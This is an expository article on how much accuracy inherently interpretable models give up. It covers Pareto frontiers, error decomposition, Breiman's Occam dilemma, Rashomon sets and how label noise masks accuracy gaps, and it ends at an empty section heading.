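# Accuracy and transparency in inherently interpretable models: the trade-off and the parameters that adjust it

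## Interpretable models and the accuracy frontier

A machine-learning model is a rule, fitted to past examples, that makes a prediction about a new case from its known features, such as a patient's age or the location of a house. An inherently interpretable model is simple enough for a person to read and follow, so its own structure explains its predictions and no second model is needed. An opaque model performs a computation that a person cannot follow directly. Examples include large neural networks and boosted tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds. These models are usually not opaque because of secrecy, since anyone who has the file can inspect every number in it. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) compares deep networks to a pseudo-random number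 generator, whose next output a person could in principle work out by hand but in practice cannot.

Requiring a model to be readable can make its predictions less accurate. Many readable models have a setting that loosens or tightens this restriction, so a researcher can vary it and measure how much accuracy the model loses at each step.

### Readable models and added explanations

The usual alternative is to keep the opaque model and explain it after training, which researchers call post-hoc explanation. One such method fits a small, readable model to the opaque model's outputs. The explanation is separate from the model it describes and can be wrong about it. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, give the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in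 which race was an important variable, and concluded that race was important in COMPAS itself. Rudin and colleagues say this inference was faulty.

When the model is its own explanation, the explanation cannot fail in this way, though it can fail in others. Calling a model *inherently interpretable* is a claim about that particular model, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) cites a warning from the researchers Jacovi and Goldberg that someone must verify the claim before relying on it. Lecture slides from SLDS-LMU, a teaching group in Munich, give two counterexamples, a linear model with a great many features and interactions and a very deep decision tree. Both are hard to read, even though linear models and decision trees are usually considered clear.

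Researchers also define the key terms differently. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects definitions from thirteen works. In some, "interpretability" and "explainability" are synonyms, while in others "explainability" refers only to post-hoc methods. Gambhir and colleagues instead use "explainability" to mean the link between a model's parts and scientific knowledge.

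Suppose a hospital wants to predict how many days a new patient will stay, using the patient's age and number of earlier admissions. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a decision tree with three leaves, or end points, first tests whether the patient has had fewer than two earlier admissions. If so, it predicts 3 days. If not, it tests whether the patient is under 70, and predicts 5 days for younger patients and 8 for the rest. For a 74-year-old with three earlier admissions, the tree predicts 8 days, and the results of the two tests fully explain how it reached that prediction.

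An additive model predicts with a sum of separate functions, one for each feature. For the same patient, it might start from a baseline of 4 days, add 1.5 for an age of 74 and add 2 for three earlier admissions, which gives 7.5 days. A doctor can plot each function as a curve and look up both amounts. The additive model adds the same 1.5 days at age 74 whatever the patient's history, whereas in the tree age matters only for patients with at least two earlier admissions. This is because a sum of one-feature functions cannot represent an interaction, in which the effect of one feature depends on the value of another.

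### Measures of accuracy

Four measures of accuracy recur in this literature. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to yes-or-no predictions. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Cross-entropy is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. Lower is better, and confident mistakes raise it sharply. Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared error of a numerical prediction, and lower is also better. Validation loss is the error function that training minimises, computed on examples kept out of training. For a language model, this is normally the cross-entropy of the next token, which is a word or piece of a word.

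These measures can disagree. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model whose probabilities are all far too high can still have an AUROC of 1 but a poor cross-entropy. The choice of test cases also affects the results. Rudin and colleagues cite an in vitro fertilisation study in which many "obvious" cases inflated the reported figure.

### Measures of transparency

A transparency measure is a number standing in for how easily a person can inspect a model. For decision trees the simplest are the count of leaves and the depth, which is the number of tests on the longest path. Neither count is enough when a single node tests a weighted sum of many features. For trees of that sort Köbschall, Hartung and Kramer (2024), in *Soft Hoeffding Tree*, count the important features in each decision rule. With $p$ features, weights $w_i$ and inputs $x_i$, feature $i$ is important if

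$$\frac{|w_i x_i|}{\sum_j |w_j x_j|} \ge \frac{1}{p},$$

that is, if it has at least an average share of the influence. The unit is features per rule, and fewer means more transparent.

Xiong, Sinha and Zhang (2026), in *Neural Additive Experts*, define additivity for models that are nearly sums of single-feature terms. It is the fraction of the variance in a feature's contribution to the prediction that the feature's own value explains, averaged over features. A strictly additive model scores 1. Schneider, Bischl and Thomas (2023), in *Multi-Objective Optimization of Performance and Interpretability of Tabular Supervised Machine Learning Models*, use three shares: the share of available features that the model uses, the share of feature pairs that interact, and the share of features whose effect is non-monotone, rising in some places and falling in others.

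Other model families need other units. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) covers models that predict from a weighted average of the answers to similar training examples. It reports relative perplexity, which is roughly the percentage of training examples that carry weight in a prediction, with 100% meaning that every example counts equally. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) study language models whose weights are mostly exactly zero. For each of 20 small Python code-completion tasks, they prune the network to the smallest circuit, or sub-network, that still performs the task at a set loss. They count the circuit's edges (its nonzero connections) and report the geometric mean over the tasks.

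All of these measures are stand-ins for interpretability. Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy", and Schneider and colleagues concede that a model with low values on all three of their shares can still be complex. Experiments with users are needed to test whether people understand a model better when its score improves.

### Dominated models and the frontier

Once each model has a score for accuracy and a score for transparency, some models drop out of consideration. A model is dominated if an alternative beats it on one of the two measures without losing on the other. Schneider and colleagues state the condition for any number of criteria, all written as costs $c_1, \dots, c_m$: setting $\lambda$ dominates setting $\lambda'$ if $c_i(\lambda) \le c_i(\lambda')$ for every $i$ and the inequality is strict for at least one. The frontier, or Pareto front, consists of the models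 that no available alternative dominates. Five invented decision trees illustrate it:

| Tree | Leaves | AUROC | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.74 | on the frontier |
| B | 6 | 0.80 | on the frontier |
| C | 8 | 0.78 | dominated by B |
| D | 15 | 0.84 | on the frontier |
| E | 40 | 0.84 | dominated by D |

Tree C has more leaves than tree B but a lower AUROC. Tree E has the same AUROC as tree D but 25 more leaves. Along the frontier, reducing the number of leaves from 15 to 6 lowers AUROC by 0.04, and reducing it from 6 to 3 lowers AUROC by another 0.06.

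Under that definition, the frontier depends on which models are available. A researcher who had trained only C and E would find both on the frontier and report that cutting a tree from 40 leaves to 8 lowers accuracy by 0.06. With B included, cutting it to 6 leaves lowers accuracy by only 0.04. Poorly trained models at the transparent end make the loss of accuracy look larger than it needs to be, and most of the rules for a fair measurement exist to prevent this.

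### Tracing a frontier with an adjustable parameter

An adjustable parameter is a setting, chosen by the user, that makes the trained model more or less transparent. Rudin and colleagues write the general case as a training objective with two terms:

$$\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{Loss}(f, z_i) + C\cdot\mathrm{InterpretabilityPenalty}(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $z_i$ is the $i$-th training example, and the penalty might be the number of leaves. At $C=0$, only accuracy counts. As $C$ grows, training gives up more accuracy to lower the penalty. Other parameters, such as a hard limit on depth or a required fraction of zero weights, also adjust this trade-off.

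To trace a frontier, the researcher trains a new model at each of several values of the parameter and plots the two scores. Xiong and colleagues did this on a dataset of California house prices. Their parameter $\lambda$ is the weight on a penalty that pushes the model towards strict additivity:

| $\lambda$ | Additivity | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.522 | 0.451 |
| 0.01 | 0.537 | 0.450 |
| 0.1 | 0.562 | 0.451 |
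| 1 | 0.639 | 0.458 |
| 10 | 0.897 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.582 |

The first increases in $\lambda$ barely reduce accuracy. On these figures, a penalised model is even both more transparent and more accurate than the unpenalised one, though the 0.001 difference in accuracy is smaller than the reported spread of 0.003. Almost all of the loss in accuracy occurs between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 100$.

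Each point on such a curve needs the same tuning effort, because a learning rate or other setting that works well at the flexible end may work badly at the strict end. *Best Practices For Empirical Meta-Algorithmic Research* (Eimer, Schäpermeier and colleagues, 2025) advises giving every method the same tuning budget and the baselines as much attention as the new method. *Inherently Interpretable Tree Ensemble Learning* (2024) describes a sweep of this kind over boosted trees with maximum depths from 1 to 5. At depth 1 each tree tests a single feature, so the ensemble is an additive model, while greater depths allow interactions between features. For each depth, the researchers drew 30 random configurations of the other settings, kept the one that did best on validation data, and refitted it on all the training data.

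The final score must come from test data that was not used to make these choices. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) confirms, for image and text models, that tuning on the test set inflates accuracy and makes comparisons with models tuned on validation data unfair. For the same reason, a curve is unreliable if its two ends were tuned on different data.

Then the whole procedure needs repeating, because training involves chance. Researchers usually do this by changing the random seed, which sets things like the network's starting weights. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found that this captures only part of the variation. Across five tasks, they varied one source of randomness at a time, 200 times each. Resampling the data changed the results most, and new starting weights generally produced less than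 half as much variance. Repeating the search for good settings produced, on average, about as much variance as new starting weights. A careful sweep therefore includes new data splits and repeated tuning as well as new seeds.

On MIMIC-II, a set of hospital records, Xiong and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.844 for XGBoost, a boosted tree ensemble, and 0.835 for the explainable boosting machine, an additive model. The gap of 0.009 is smaller than either of the reported spreads, 0.012 and 0.011. Unless the runs are paired on the same splits, these figures cannot establish that additivity lowered accuracy on this dataset.

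The last check is to compare each end of the curve with the best models built for that purpose alone. On the house-price data, Xiong and colleagues' sweep has an RMSE of 0.582 at the strictly additive end and 0.451 at the flexible end, a gap of 0.131. They also trained five purpose-built additive models with curved feature functions on the same data, and all five did better than the sweep's additive end, with RMSEs between 0.558 and 0.572. Using the best of these as the additive end reduces the gap to 0.107, so about a fifth of the original gap came from the method rather than from additivity. The flexible end is closer to its benchmark, XGBoost, which has an RMSE of 0.443.

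The adjustable model can also come out ahead in this check. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, a nearest-neighbour version of the new method scored about 5 percentage points higher than standard nearest neighbours at comparable sparsity, averaged over 55 datasets. A curve drawn for the standard method alone would have overstated the accuracy lost by consulting few examples.

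### One curve, one family

Even a carefully measured curve shows the accuracy lost to transparency for only one family of models and one transparency measure. A different readable family may do better on the same data. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 tabular datasets. On the regression tasks, explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, dominated the ranking. For such a task, varying the number of leaves in a decision tree measures the accuracy lost by insisting on a small tree. Someone who accepts an additive model or a formula might lose much less.

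The loss of accuracy also depends on which kind of readability the user demands. On the house prices, the gap in error between the best purpose-built additive model and XGBoost is 0.115. Additive models that also include functions of two features at a time reduce the error to 0.476, which closes about 70% of that gap. They are harder to read, because with $n$ features there are up to $n(n-1)/2$ pairs to inspect as well as the $n$ single curves. There is no common measure for comparing those extra plots with leaves or circuit edges, and Gambhir and colleagues call their own ranking of model types by interpretability subjective.

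The frontier for a family of models can also shift. Gao and colleagues found that making a language model sparser at a fixed size moved it along the frontier, giving smaller circuits but a higher loss. When they enlarged the model and held the number of nonzero weights constant, both circuit size and loss improved, so the increase in loss measured at one size was partly due to that size.

The general loss of accuracy from transparency would be the gap between the best opaque model and the best readable model of any kind, including kinds not yet tried on the data. Rudin and colleagues hold that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, particularly in very small models, but that no evidence supports a general trade-off with interpretability. This contradicts the statistician Leo Breiman's claim that accuracy and simplicity conflict. The house-price figures are compatible with Rudin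 and colleagues' position. Strict additivity reduces accuracy on that dataset, but most of the loss disappears if the reader accepts plots of two features at a time.

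## When a simpler form costs accuracy and when it does not

The accuracy lost by restricting models to readable forms depends on the pattern in the data, the number of training examples and the algorithm that fits the model. Each accounts for a separate part of a model's error, and the restriction can raise one part while lowering another.

### Three parts of a model's error

Interpretability has no agreed definition, so *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) assumes that some of the models training could produce have already been marked as interpretable. These form a subset $\mathcal{H}_I$ of the full class $\mathcal{H}$, such as all trees with at most ten leaves. Requiring an interpretable model then means choosing from $\mathcal{H}_I$ instead of $\mathcal{H}$, and standard results from statistical learning theory apply regardless of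 why those models were marked.

Let $R(h)$ be the probability that model $h$ misclassifies a new case. Within a class, let $h^*$ be the model with the lowest $R$, $\hat h$ the model with the fewest mistakes on the training data, and $\tilde h$ the model that the algorithm actually returns. Then

$$R(\tilde h) = \underbrace{R(h^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{R(\hat h)-R(h^*)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{R(\tilde h)-R(\hat h)}_{\text{search}}$$

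Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. It is high when no model of that form can express the pattern, and it includes mistakes that no model could avoid because some outcomes are partly random. Estimation error arises because a finite training set is a slightly misleading sample, so the model that fits it best is rarely the best one for new cases. Search error arises when the algorithm fails to find the best-fitting model. Search error can be negative, since a model that fits the training data less closely sometimes predicts new cases better.

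Every model in $\mathcal{H}_I$ is also in $\mathcal{H}$, so restricting the class can never lower the approximation error. It can lower the estimation error. For a class of yes-or-no models trained on $m$ examples, the estimation error is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{VC} + \log(1/\delta)}{m}},$$

where VC, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. A subset of a class never has a larger VC dimension than the class itself. The following invented figures, in percent, show what happens when the estimation error shrinks with the square root of $m$:

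| Class | Examples | Approximation | Estimation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 200 | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Readable | 200 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Flexible | 20,000 | 5 | 0.8 | 5.8 |
| Readable | 20,000 | 8 | 0.2 | 8.2 |

With 200 examples the readable class is 3 points better, and with 20,000 it is 2.4 points worse. Dziugaite and colleagues conclude that almost any relation between accuracy and interpretability can occur. With far more data than the flexible class requires, only the approximation errors matter, so the restriction either lowers accuracy or makes no difference, while with less data it may improve accuracy.

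Even when data are scarce, the larger class can be the better choice. When a class contains a nearly perfect model, its estimation error can shrink in proportion to $C/m$, where $C$ is the capacity of the class, instead of $\sqrt{C/m}$. Suppose there are $m = 10{,}000$ examples, and a flexible class with capacity 100 contains a nearly perfect model but a readable class with capacity 10 does not. Ignoring constants, the bound on estimation error is 100/10,000 = 1% for the flexible class and $\sqrt{10/10{,}000}$, about 3.2%, for the readable one, whose best model is also less accurate.

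The analysis assumes that analysts decide which models count as readable without looking at the training data. In practice they often break this condition, for example by training several models and keeping the one whose explanation looks sensible. The class then depends on the data, and the guarantees no longer hold. Dziugaite and colleagues leave that case as an open problem.

### A diagonal boundary and a product

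Two small examples show how large the approximation error can be, and how completely it can vanish under a different readable form.

Suppose that cases spread evenly over the unit square and the correct answer is "yes" whenever $x_2 > x_1$, as when a nurse asks whether today's reading is higher than yesterday's. A tree of single-feature splits, each of which tests one input against a threshold, can cut the square only along horizontal and vertical lines. It has to imitate the diagonal with a staircase. Divide the square into $k$ equal columns and split each one at the height where the diagonal crosses its middle. In every column the tree misclassifies two small triangles, each with two sides of length $1/(2k)$ and an area of $1/(8k^2)$. Over all the columns the error is

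$$k \times 2 \times \frac{1}{8k^2} = \frac{1}{4k}.$$

An error of 1% takes 25 columns, and with two leaves per column that makes 50 leaves. An error of 0.1% takes 500.

No other arrangement of the leaves would do better. If the diagonal crosses a leaf over a horizontal stretch of length $a$, the leaf contains a square of side $a$ that the diagonal cuts in half, so the leaf misclassifies an area of at least $a^2/2$ whichever answer it gives. The stretches add up to 1, and the total error is smallest when they are equal. A tree with $L$ leaves therefore has an error of at least $1/(2L)$, so it needs at least 50 leaves to reach an error of 1%.

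A many-feature split tests a weighted sum of several inputs. One such split, on whether $x_2 - x_1$ is above zero, separates the two answers without error and needs only two leaves. A single-feature split gives the same result if the analyst adds the difference between the readings as a new feature. The staircase also raises the estimation error, because the tree has to learn 25 thresholds, each from the cases in its own column. With 100 training examples, each column has about four.

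For additive models the difficult pattern is an interaction. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be independent, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half, and let $y = x_1 x_2$. Once $x_1$ is known, $y$ is still equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$, and the same is true for $x_2$. Neither feature on its own carries any information about the answer. For any additive model $f(x) = c + f_1(x_1) + f_2(x_2)$ it follows that $E[y f] = 0$, so the mean squared error is

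$$E[(y-f)^2] = E[y^2] - 2E[yf] + E[f^2] = 1 + E[f^2].$$

The squared error is smallest when $f$ is zero everywhere, so the best additive model ignores both features and explains none of the variance. A tree with four leaves, or an additive model with one two-feature function, predicts $y$ perfectly. More data would not help the purely additive model, because all of its error is approximation error. The loss in accuracy looks smaller on a cruder measure, the share of combinations classified correctly. An additive score with a cut-off can predict "+1" only when both inputs are $+1$, which is right for three of the four combinations.

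The cost also depends on how the inputs are distributed. Suppose that each one equals $+1$ in 90% of cases, so that its mean is $\mu = 0.8$. The product then splits into an additive part and a remainder:

$$x_1x_2 = \underbrace{\mu x_1 + \mu x_2 - \mu^2}_{\text{additive}} + \underbrace{(x_1-\mu)(x_2-\mu)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The remainder has variance $(1-\mu^2)^2 = 0.130$ and $y$ has variance $1-\mu^4 = 0.590$, so an additive model now explains 78% of the variance of the same function. An interaction in the mechanism that produced the data therefore does not by itself mean that an additive model will predict badly.

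### Readable models that are hard to find

The product also shows how search error arises. Many tree algorithms are greedy, meaning they choose each split for its immediate gain and never revise it. For $y = x_1x_2$, neither feature gives any gain at the first node, so a greedy algorithm cannot distinguish either one from an irrelevant feature at that node. If it stops when no split helps, it returns a single leaf, even though a perfect tree with four leaves exists.

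Better algorithms can fix some of this, but for certain readable forms the difficulty is more fundamental. Dziugaite and colleagues take an example from a learning theory textbook, a rule with three alternatives, each joining any number of yes-or-no conditions with "and". Such a rule might class a patient as high-risk if the patient is over 70 and smokes, or has diabetes and two earlier admissions, or has a fever and takes steroids. No algorithm can reliably find an accurate rule of this form in a time that grows only polynomially with the number of features $n$, unless two classes of computational problem, RP and NP, are equal.

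The search becomes computationally easy if the rule can take a less readable form. Multiplying out the brackets turns the rule above into eight clauses joined by "and", each with one condition from every alternative, such as "over 70, or diabetic, or feverish". An algorithm can treat each possible triple of conditions as a new feature, which gives $(2n)^3$ new features, or 64,000 for 20 original ones. It can then find a list of triples that fits the data in polynomial time. Such a list can express every rule that the three alternatives could, so its approximation error is no higher. However, it needs more training data, by a factor of roughly $n^2/3$ according to the textbook bounds, and a long list of triples is hard to read.

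### Breiman, Hoadley and Rudin

The best-known claim that simplicity costs accuracy comes from Breiman (2001), who wrote that in prediction the two "are in conflict" and named this conflict the Occam dilemma. Part of the evidence was a comparison between single decision trees and random forests, in which many trees vote on the answer. The single trees came from CART, a greedy algorithm that Breiman and three co-authors had published in 1984. Six of the ten datasets gave these error rates on test data, in percent:

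| Dataset | Single tree | Forest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 | 1.1 |
| DNA | 6.2 | 3.9 | 2.3 |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Glass | 30.4 | 22.0 | 8.4 |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 | 9.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 | 10.9 |

Breiman graded decision trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and random forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. He advised aiming for accuracy first and then trying to understand the model.

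The gaps combine all three parts of the error. Breiman noticed that removing 2–3% of the training data could produce quite a different tree with almost the same test error. Averaging many such trees reduces the estimation error, and CART's greedy choices add search error. The table therefore compares algorithms, and its gap on handwritten digits could be larger or smaller than the gap for the best tree of the same size.

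Bruce Hoadley, who built credit-scoring models at the company Fair, Isaac, replied in a comment printed with Breiman's paper. A credit scorecard divides each characteristic of an applicant into intervals, gives each interval a number of points and adds up the points, which makes it an additive model. Hoadley found that every scorecard using between 27 and 36 of the 36 available characteristics performed equally well on the test sample. He kept the one with 27, which had 162 point values, and then tried to capture interactions by adding adjustments for overlapping groups of applicants, but none of them improved the test result. A colleague had earlier trained a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data, and the scorecard slightly outperformed it.

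Hoadley suggested that some characteristics were standing in for the missing interactions, much as the lopsided inputs above let an additive model capture most of a product. A typical scorecard at the company used about 15 characteristics. Hoadley's larger scorecard beat that traditional kind on the original test sample and on three more that the company collected one, two and three years later. Additivity does not seem to have reduced accuracy on these data, but using fewer characteristics did. Hoadley did not claim that the result would hold on every dataset. Breiman answered that the Fair, Isaac method "is an exception", and that interpretability is a secondary goal in credit rating.

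Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, sides with Hoadley and calls such results the norm. Rudin thinks that by "simple" Breiman meant only plain linear models and CART trees. The risk of reoffending falls with age and then levels off. A linear model cannot follow that curve because its score must change with age at a constant rate, but an additive model can, and it still fits on a sheet of paper. Breiman also judged decision trees in general by the performance of CART. Algorithms can now search for the best small tree, which computers in 1984 were not powerful enough to do. In terms of the three parts, Rudin attributes Breiman's gap to the approximation error of linear models and the search error of CART.

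In 2007, Rudin began working on a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City from dispatchers' trouble tickets and cable records that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and support vector machines, which are more flexible, predicted no better than logistic regression, a linear model. The engineers could read the linear model, and their comments helped the team correct the data, which made the predictions more accurate.

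Breiman's linear models and CART trees were a narrow sample of readable models, so Rudin's criticism undermines the general claim. It does not establish how much of each accuracy gap a better tree would have closed, because Rudin argues from theory and other datasets and does not rerun Breiman's comparisons. For the letter and digit datasets, Rudin's theory gives little reason to expect that a small tree would have closed the gap.

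### From noisy data to simple models

That theory starts from an observation that Breiman made in the same paper. Choosing the best five of 30 variables for a linear regression means comparing about 140,000 combinations, and there are usually many whose error is within 1% of the lowest. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after the 1950 film in which witnesses to a crime give conflicting accounts of it. The Rashomon set is the set of all models in a class $\mathcal{F}$ whose training loss $\hat L$ is within a margin $\theta$ of the best:

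$$\{f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat L(f) \le \hat L(\hat f) + \theta\}$$

The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to the Rashomon set. Rudin argues that when the Rashomon set is large, accuracy and simplicity do not normally conflict, because some of the many good models are likely to be simple.

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* why large Rashomon sets might be common. They start with label noise, modeled by flipping each yes-or-no label independently with probability $\rho$, and prove that flipping more labels increases the variance of a model's loss from case to case. For example, a model that is wrong 5% of the time has a loss variance of $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$. If 20% of labels flip, the model disagrees with the recorded label 23% of the time, and the variance rises to 0.177.

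Higher variance makes the training error a worse guide to the error on new cases. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the true Rashomon set, which uses the error on the whole population in place of the training error, satisfies

$$L(f) - \hat L(f) \le \frac{2}{3n}\log\frac{N}{\delta} + \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}\log\frac{N}{\delta}}.$$

Here $L$ is the error on new cases, $n$ the number of training examples, $N$ the number of models in the set and $\sigma^2$ the largest loss variance among them. If $\sigma^2$ rises from 0.0475 to 0.177, the second term nearly doubles. The formula gives only an upper limit, so the gap between training and test error may be larger but need not be.

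An analyst who sees that gap on validation data will usually move to a simpler model class. Semenova and colleagues tested this step experimentally on four datasets. They added increasing amounts of label noise and used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the data, to choose the depth of a CART tree. As the noise increased, the chosen trees became shallower. In a similar experiment with boosted trees, the best number of trees fell.

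Good models make up a larger share of the simpler class. With ten yes-or-no features, there are 40 complete trees of depth 1 and 12,960 of depth 2, if no path tests the same feature twice. Most of the additional trees are bad, so the total number of trees grows faster than the number of good ones. The 2023 paper proves that this share, the Rashomon ratio, is higher for shallower trees under two main assumptions. Every leaf of every good tree must classify clearly more training cases correctly than incorrectly, and the data must include some features that are too weak to produce a good tree alone. The paper also calculates the ratio for trees of depth 1 to 7 on 14 datasets and for linear models with one to four features on six. For the linear models, it counts patterns of predictions instead of models. In both cases, the ratio fell as the models became more complex.

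*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) supplies the last step, from many good models to simple ones. It assumes that every good model in the complex class has a simple model close to it, and that the loss changes only gradually between nearby models. Under these assumptions, a Rashomon set large enough to hold several separate balls of models contains at least one simple model in each ball. The paper also works out an artificial case in which the simple class is a random sample from 100,000 complex models. If 1% of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for the simple class to perform nearly as well as the complex one with 99% probability. If only 0.1% are good, the sample must contain 5,156 models.

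### Where the argument can fail

The Rashomon ratio compares models with the best one *in their own class*, so it can be high among shallow trees even if every shallow tree is less accurate than some deep one. The evidence that the simpler class loses no accuracy is the validation score that led the analyst to choose it, which depends on the size of the training set as well as on the noise. With more data, the estimation error of deep trees falls, and cross-validation may favour them again.

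The existence of a nearby simple model is also an assumption, and both of the small examples above violate it. No additive model comes close to $y = x_1x_2$ with fair, independent inputs, and no tree with three leaves comes close to the diagonal boundary. Semenova and colleagues list several guarantees from approximation theory in the 2019 paper. One concerns functions that are constant on each of $N$ fixed regions, as a tree's predictions are constant on each leaf. For smooth targets with $d$ features, the bound on the error of these functions shrinks in proportion to $N^{-1/d}$. Halving the bound takes four times as many regions with two features, and 1,024 times as many with ten. A small tree can therefore be far from a good model that uses many features at once.

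The same paper acknowledges that most of its conditions are hard to verify in practice. It recommends running several standard methods first. If they all perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, and a search for a readable model is more likely to succeed. The paper also reports how the lowest training error changes as the model class grows, on 52 public datasets. On all of them, the error first fell while the Rashomon ratio stayed about the same or grew, then levelled off while the ratio fell, so further complexity brought little gain even on the training data.

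Rudin and colleagues exclude one kind of task. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) gives the example of a complicated function that produces the labels without noise. Rudin puts computer vision and language in this group, because the correct label for a given input, such as whether a picture contains a chair, does not vary. Large neural networks dominate these tasks, and Rudin does not expect the Rashomon effect to be as strong there. Breiman's table fits this division fairly well, with a small accuracy gap for diabetes and large ones for letters and digits. The glass data fit less well, because the forest's 22% error rate suggests noise, yet the gap is 8.4 points. However, a high error rate does not prove that the labels are noisy, and with only 214 examples in six classes, much of that gap could be estimation error.

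Low noise does not make a complex model necessary either. The diagonal boundary has no noise, and a single many-feature split reproduces it exactly. Breiman used "noise" for the effect of unmeasured variables, so a task's noise shrinks when more of them are measured. Reoffending may look almost random given only a person's age and number of past crimes, but less so given richer records. A simple model that is as accurate as any other on today's features might therefore be less accurate than some of them on better features.

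### How label noise hides a gap

Noise also makes two models look more alike than they are, by arithmetic alone. Let a model be right about the true answer with probability $a$, and let a random fraction $r$ of the recorded labels be wrong. The model agrees with the record when it is right and the label is correct, or when it is wrong and the label is wrong too:

$$a(1-r) + (1-a)r = r + (1-2r)a$$

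The difference between two models shrinks by the factor $1-2r$. For a simple model that is right 95% of the time and a complex one that is right 99% of the time, the measured accuracies are:

| Wrong labels | Simple model | Complex model | Measured gap | Test cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0% | 99.0% | 4.0 points | 140 |
| 10% | 86.0% | 89.2% | 3.2 points | 850 |
| 20% | 77.0% | 79.4% | 2.4 points | 2,400 |
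| 40% | 59.0% | 59.8% | 0.8 points | 30,000 |

The last column gives the approximate number of test cases per model at which the gap reaches two standard errors, if the models are tested on separate samples. Testing both models on the same cases reduces these numbers but does not widen the gap. With 20% of labels wrong and a few hundred separate test cases for each model, a researcher could easily conclude that the two are equally accurate, although the simple one makes five times as many real mistakes. The studies that Semenova and colleagues cite in their 2023 paper found that between 8% and 38.5% of labels in real datasets were wrong.

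Whether the hidden gap matters depends on the kind of noise. If a clerk has entered some diagnoses incorrectly, each patient still has a true diagnosis, and the complex model gets four more in every hundred right than the simple one. If the outcome depends partly on chance, as with a relapse within two years, there is no cleaner label than the recorded one, and the simple model is less accurate by only 2.4 points. In the 2023 paper, label noise includes both clerical errors and chance events, such as whether a released prisoner finds a job.

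The same arithmetic probably explains part of another result in that paper. The researchers flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, with 25 random draws at each noise level, and found that the number of depth-4 trees in the Rashomon set grew on average. The margin $\theta$ applies to error on the noisy labels, so when 25% of the labels are flipped, a margin of 2 points allows models that are on average up to 4 points worse on the original labels. Some trees can therefore enter the set without becoming more accurate.

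Noise can also support the stronger claim that a simple model is truly as good as a complex one, because it affects estimation error. Noisy labels mislead a flexible model more than a restricted one during training, so with limited data the restricted model can be as accurate or more accurate, even on clean test labels. This advantage disappears with unlimited data and random label flips. The formula then preserves the order of the models, so the class that contains the better model for clean labels also contains the better one for noisy labels. Similar scores on noisy test data can mean either that the simple model has caught up or that the noise hides its deficit. When the noise comes from recording errors, a test set with carefully checked labels can show which is true. Random flips are the mildest case. If errors depend on the features, for instance because police record offences more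 often in some districts, a model can raise its measured accuracy by learning the errors.

### Whether a general trade-off exists

In *Shaking up the dogma*, the philosophers Grote and Buchholz say they know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability trade off. They contrast this with algorithmic fairness, where a theorem shows that certain statistical criteria are incompatible. One obstacle to a similar proof is that accuracy is narrowly defined, while the meaning of interpretability depends on context.

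We can prove a trade-off between readability and accuracy once we fix the class of readable models. The calculation for $y = x_1x_2$ is such a proof for additive models and that distribution of inputs. A paper by Dziugaite and colleagues gives a framework in which no proof can cover every readable form and every dataset, because the subset marked as readable may contain the best model. Oddly, Grote and Buchholz list that paper among the works that take the trade-off for granted.

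Grote and Buchholz accept for the sake of argument that the trade-off exists, and look for ways to avoid it. They agree that Rudin's approach can deliver both accuracy and interpretability, but only where the data are structured and the features have a natural meaning. They think machine learning is most useful on other data, such as images. For some of those tasks, they don't consider the choice between accuracy and interpretability hard. They think it reasonable to put accuracy first with AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, because researchers can check its hypotheses by experiment.

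Medical images are harder, because a doctor needs to know when to distrust a prediction. Grote and Buchholz point to neural networks that compare parts of a new image with typical parts learned from earlier ones. One such network classified lesions on mammograms with close to the best available accuracy. Grote and Buchholz acknowledge that "interpretable" has a different meaning in this example. The network is neither small nor simple, and a doctor can follow it only because its comparisons resemble the ones doctors make.

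## Hard and soft routing in decision trees

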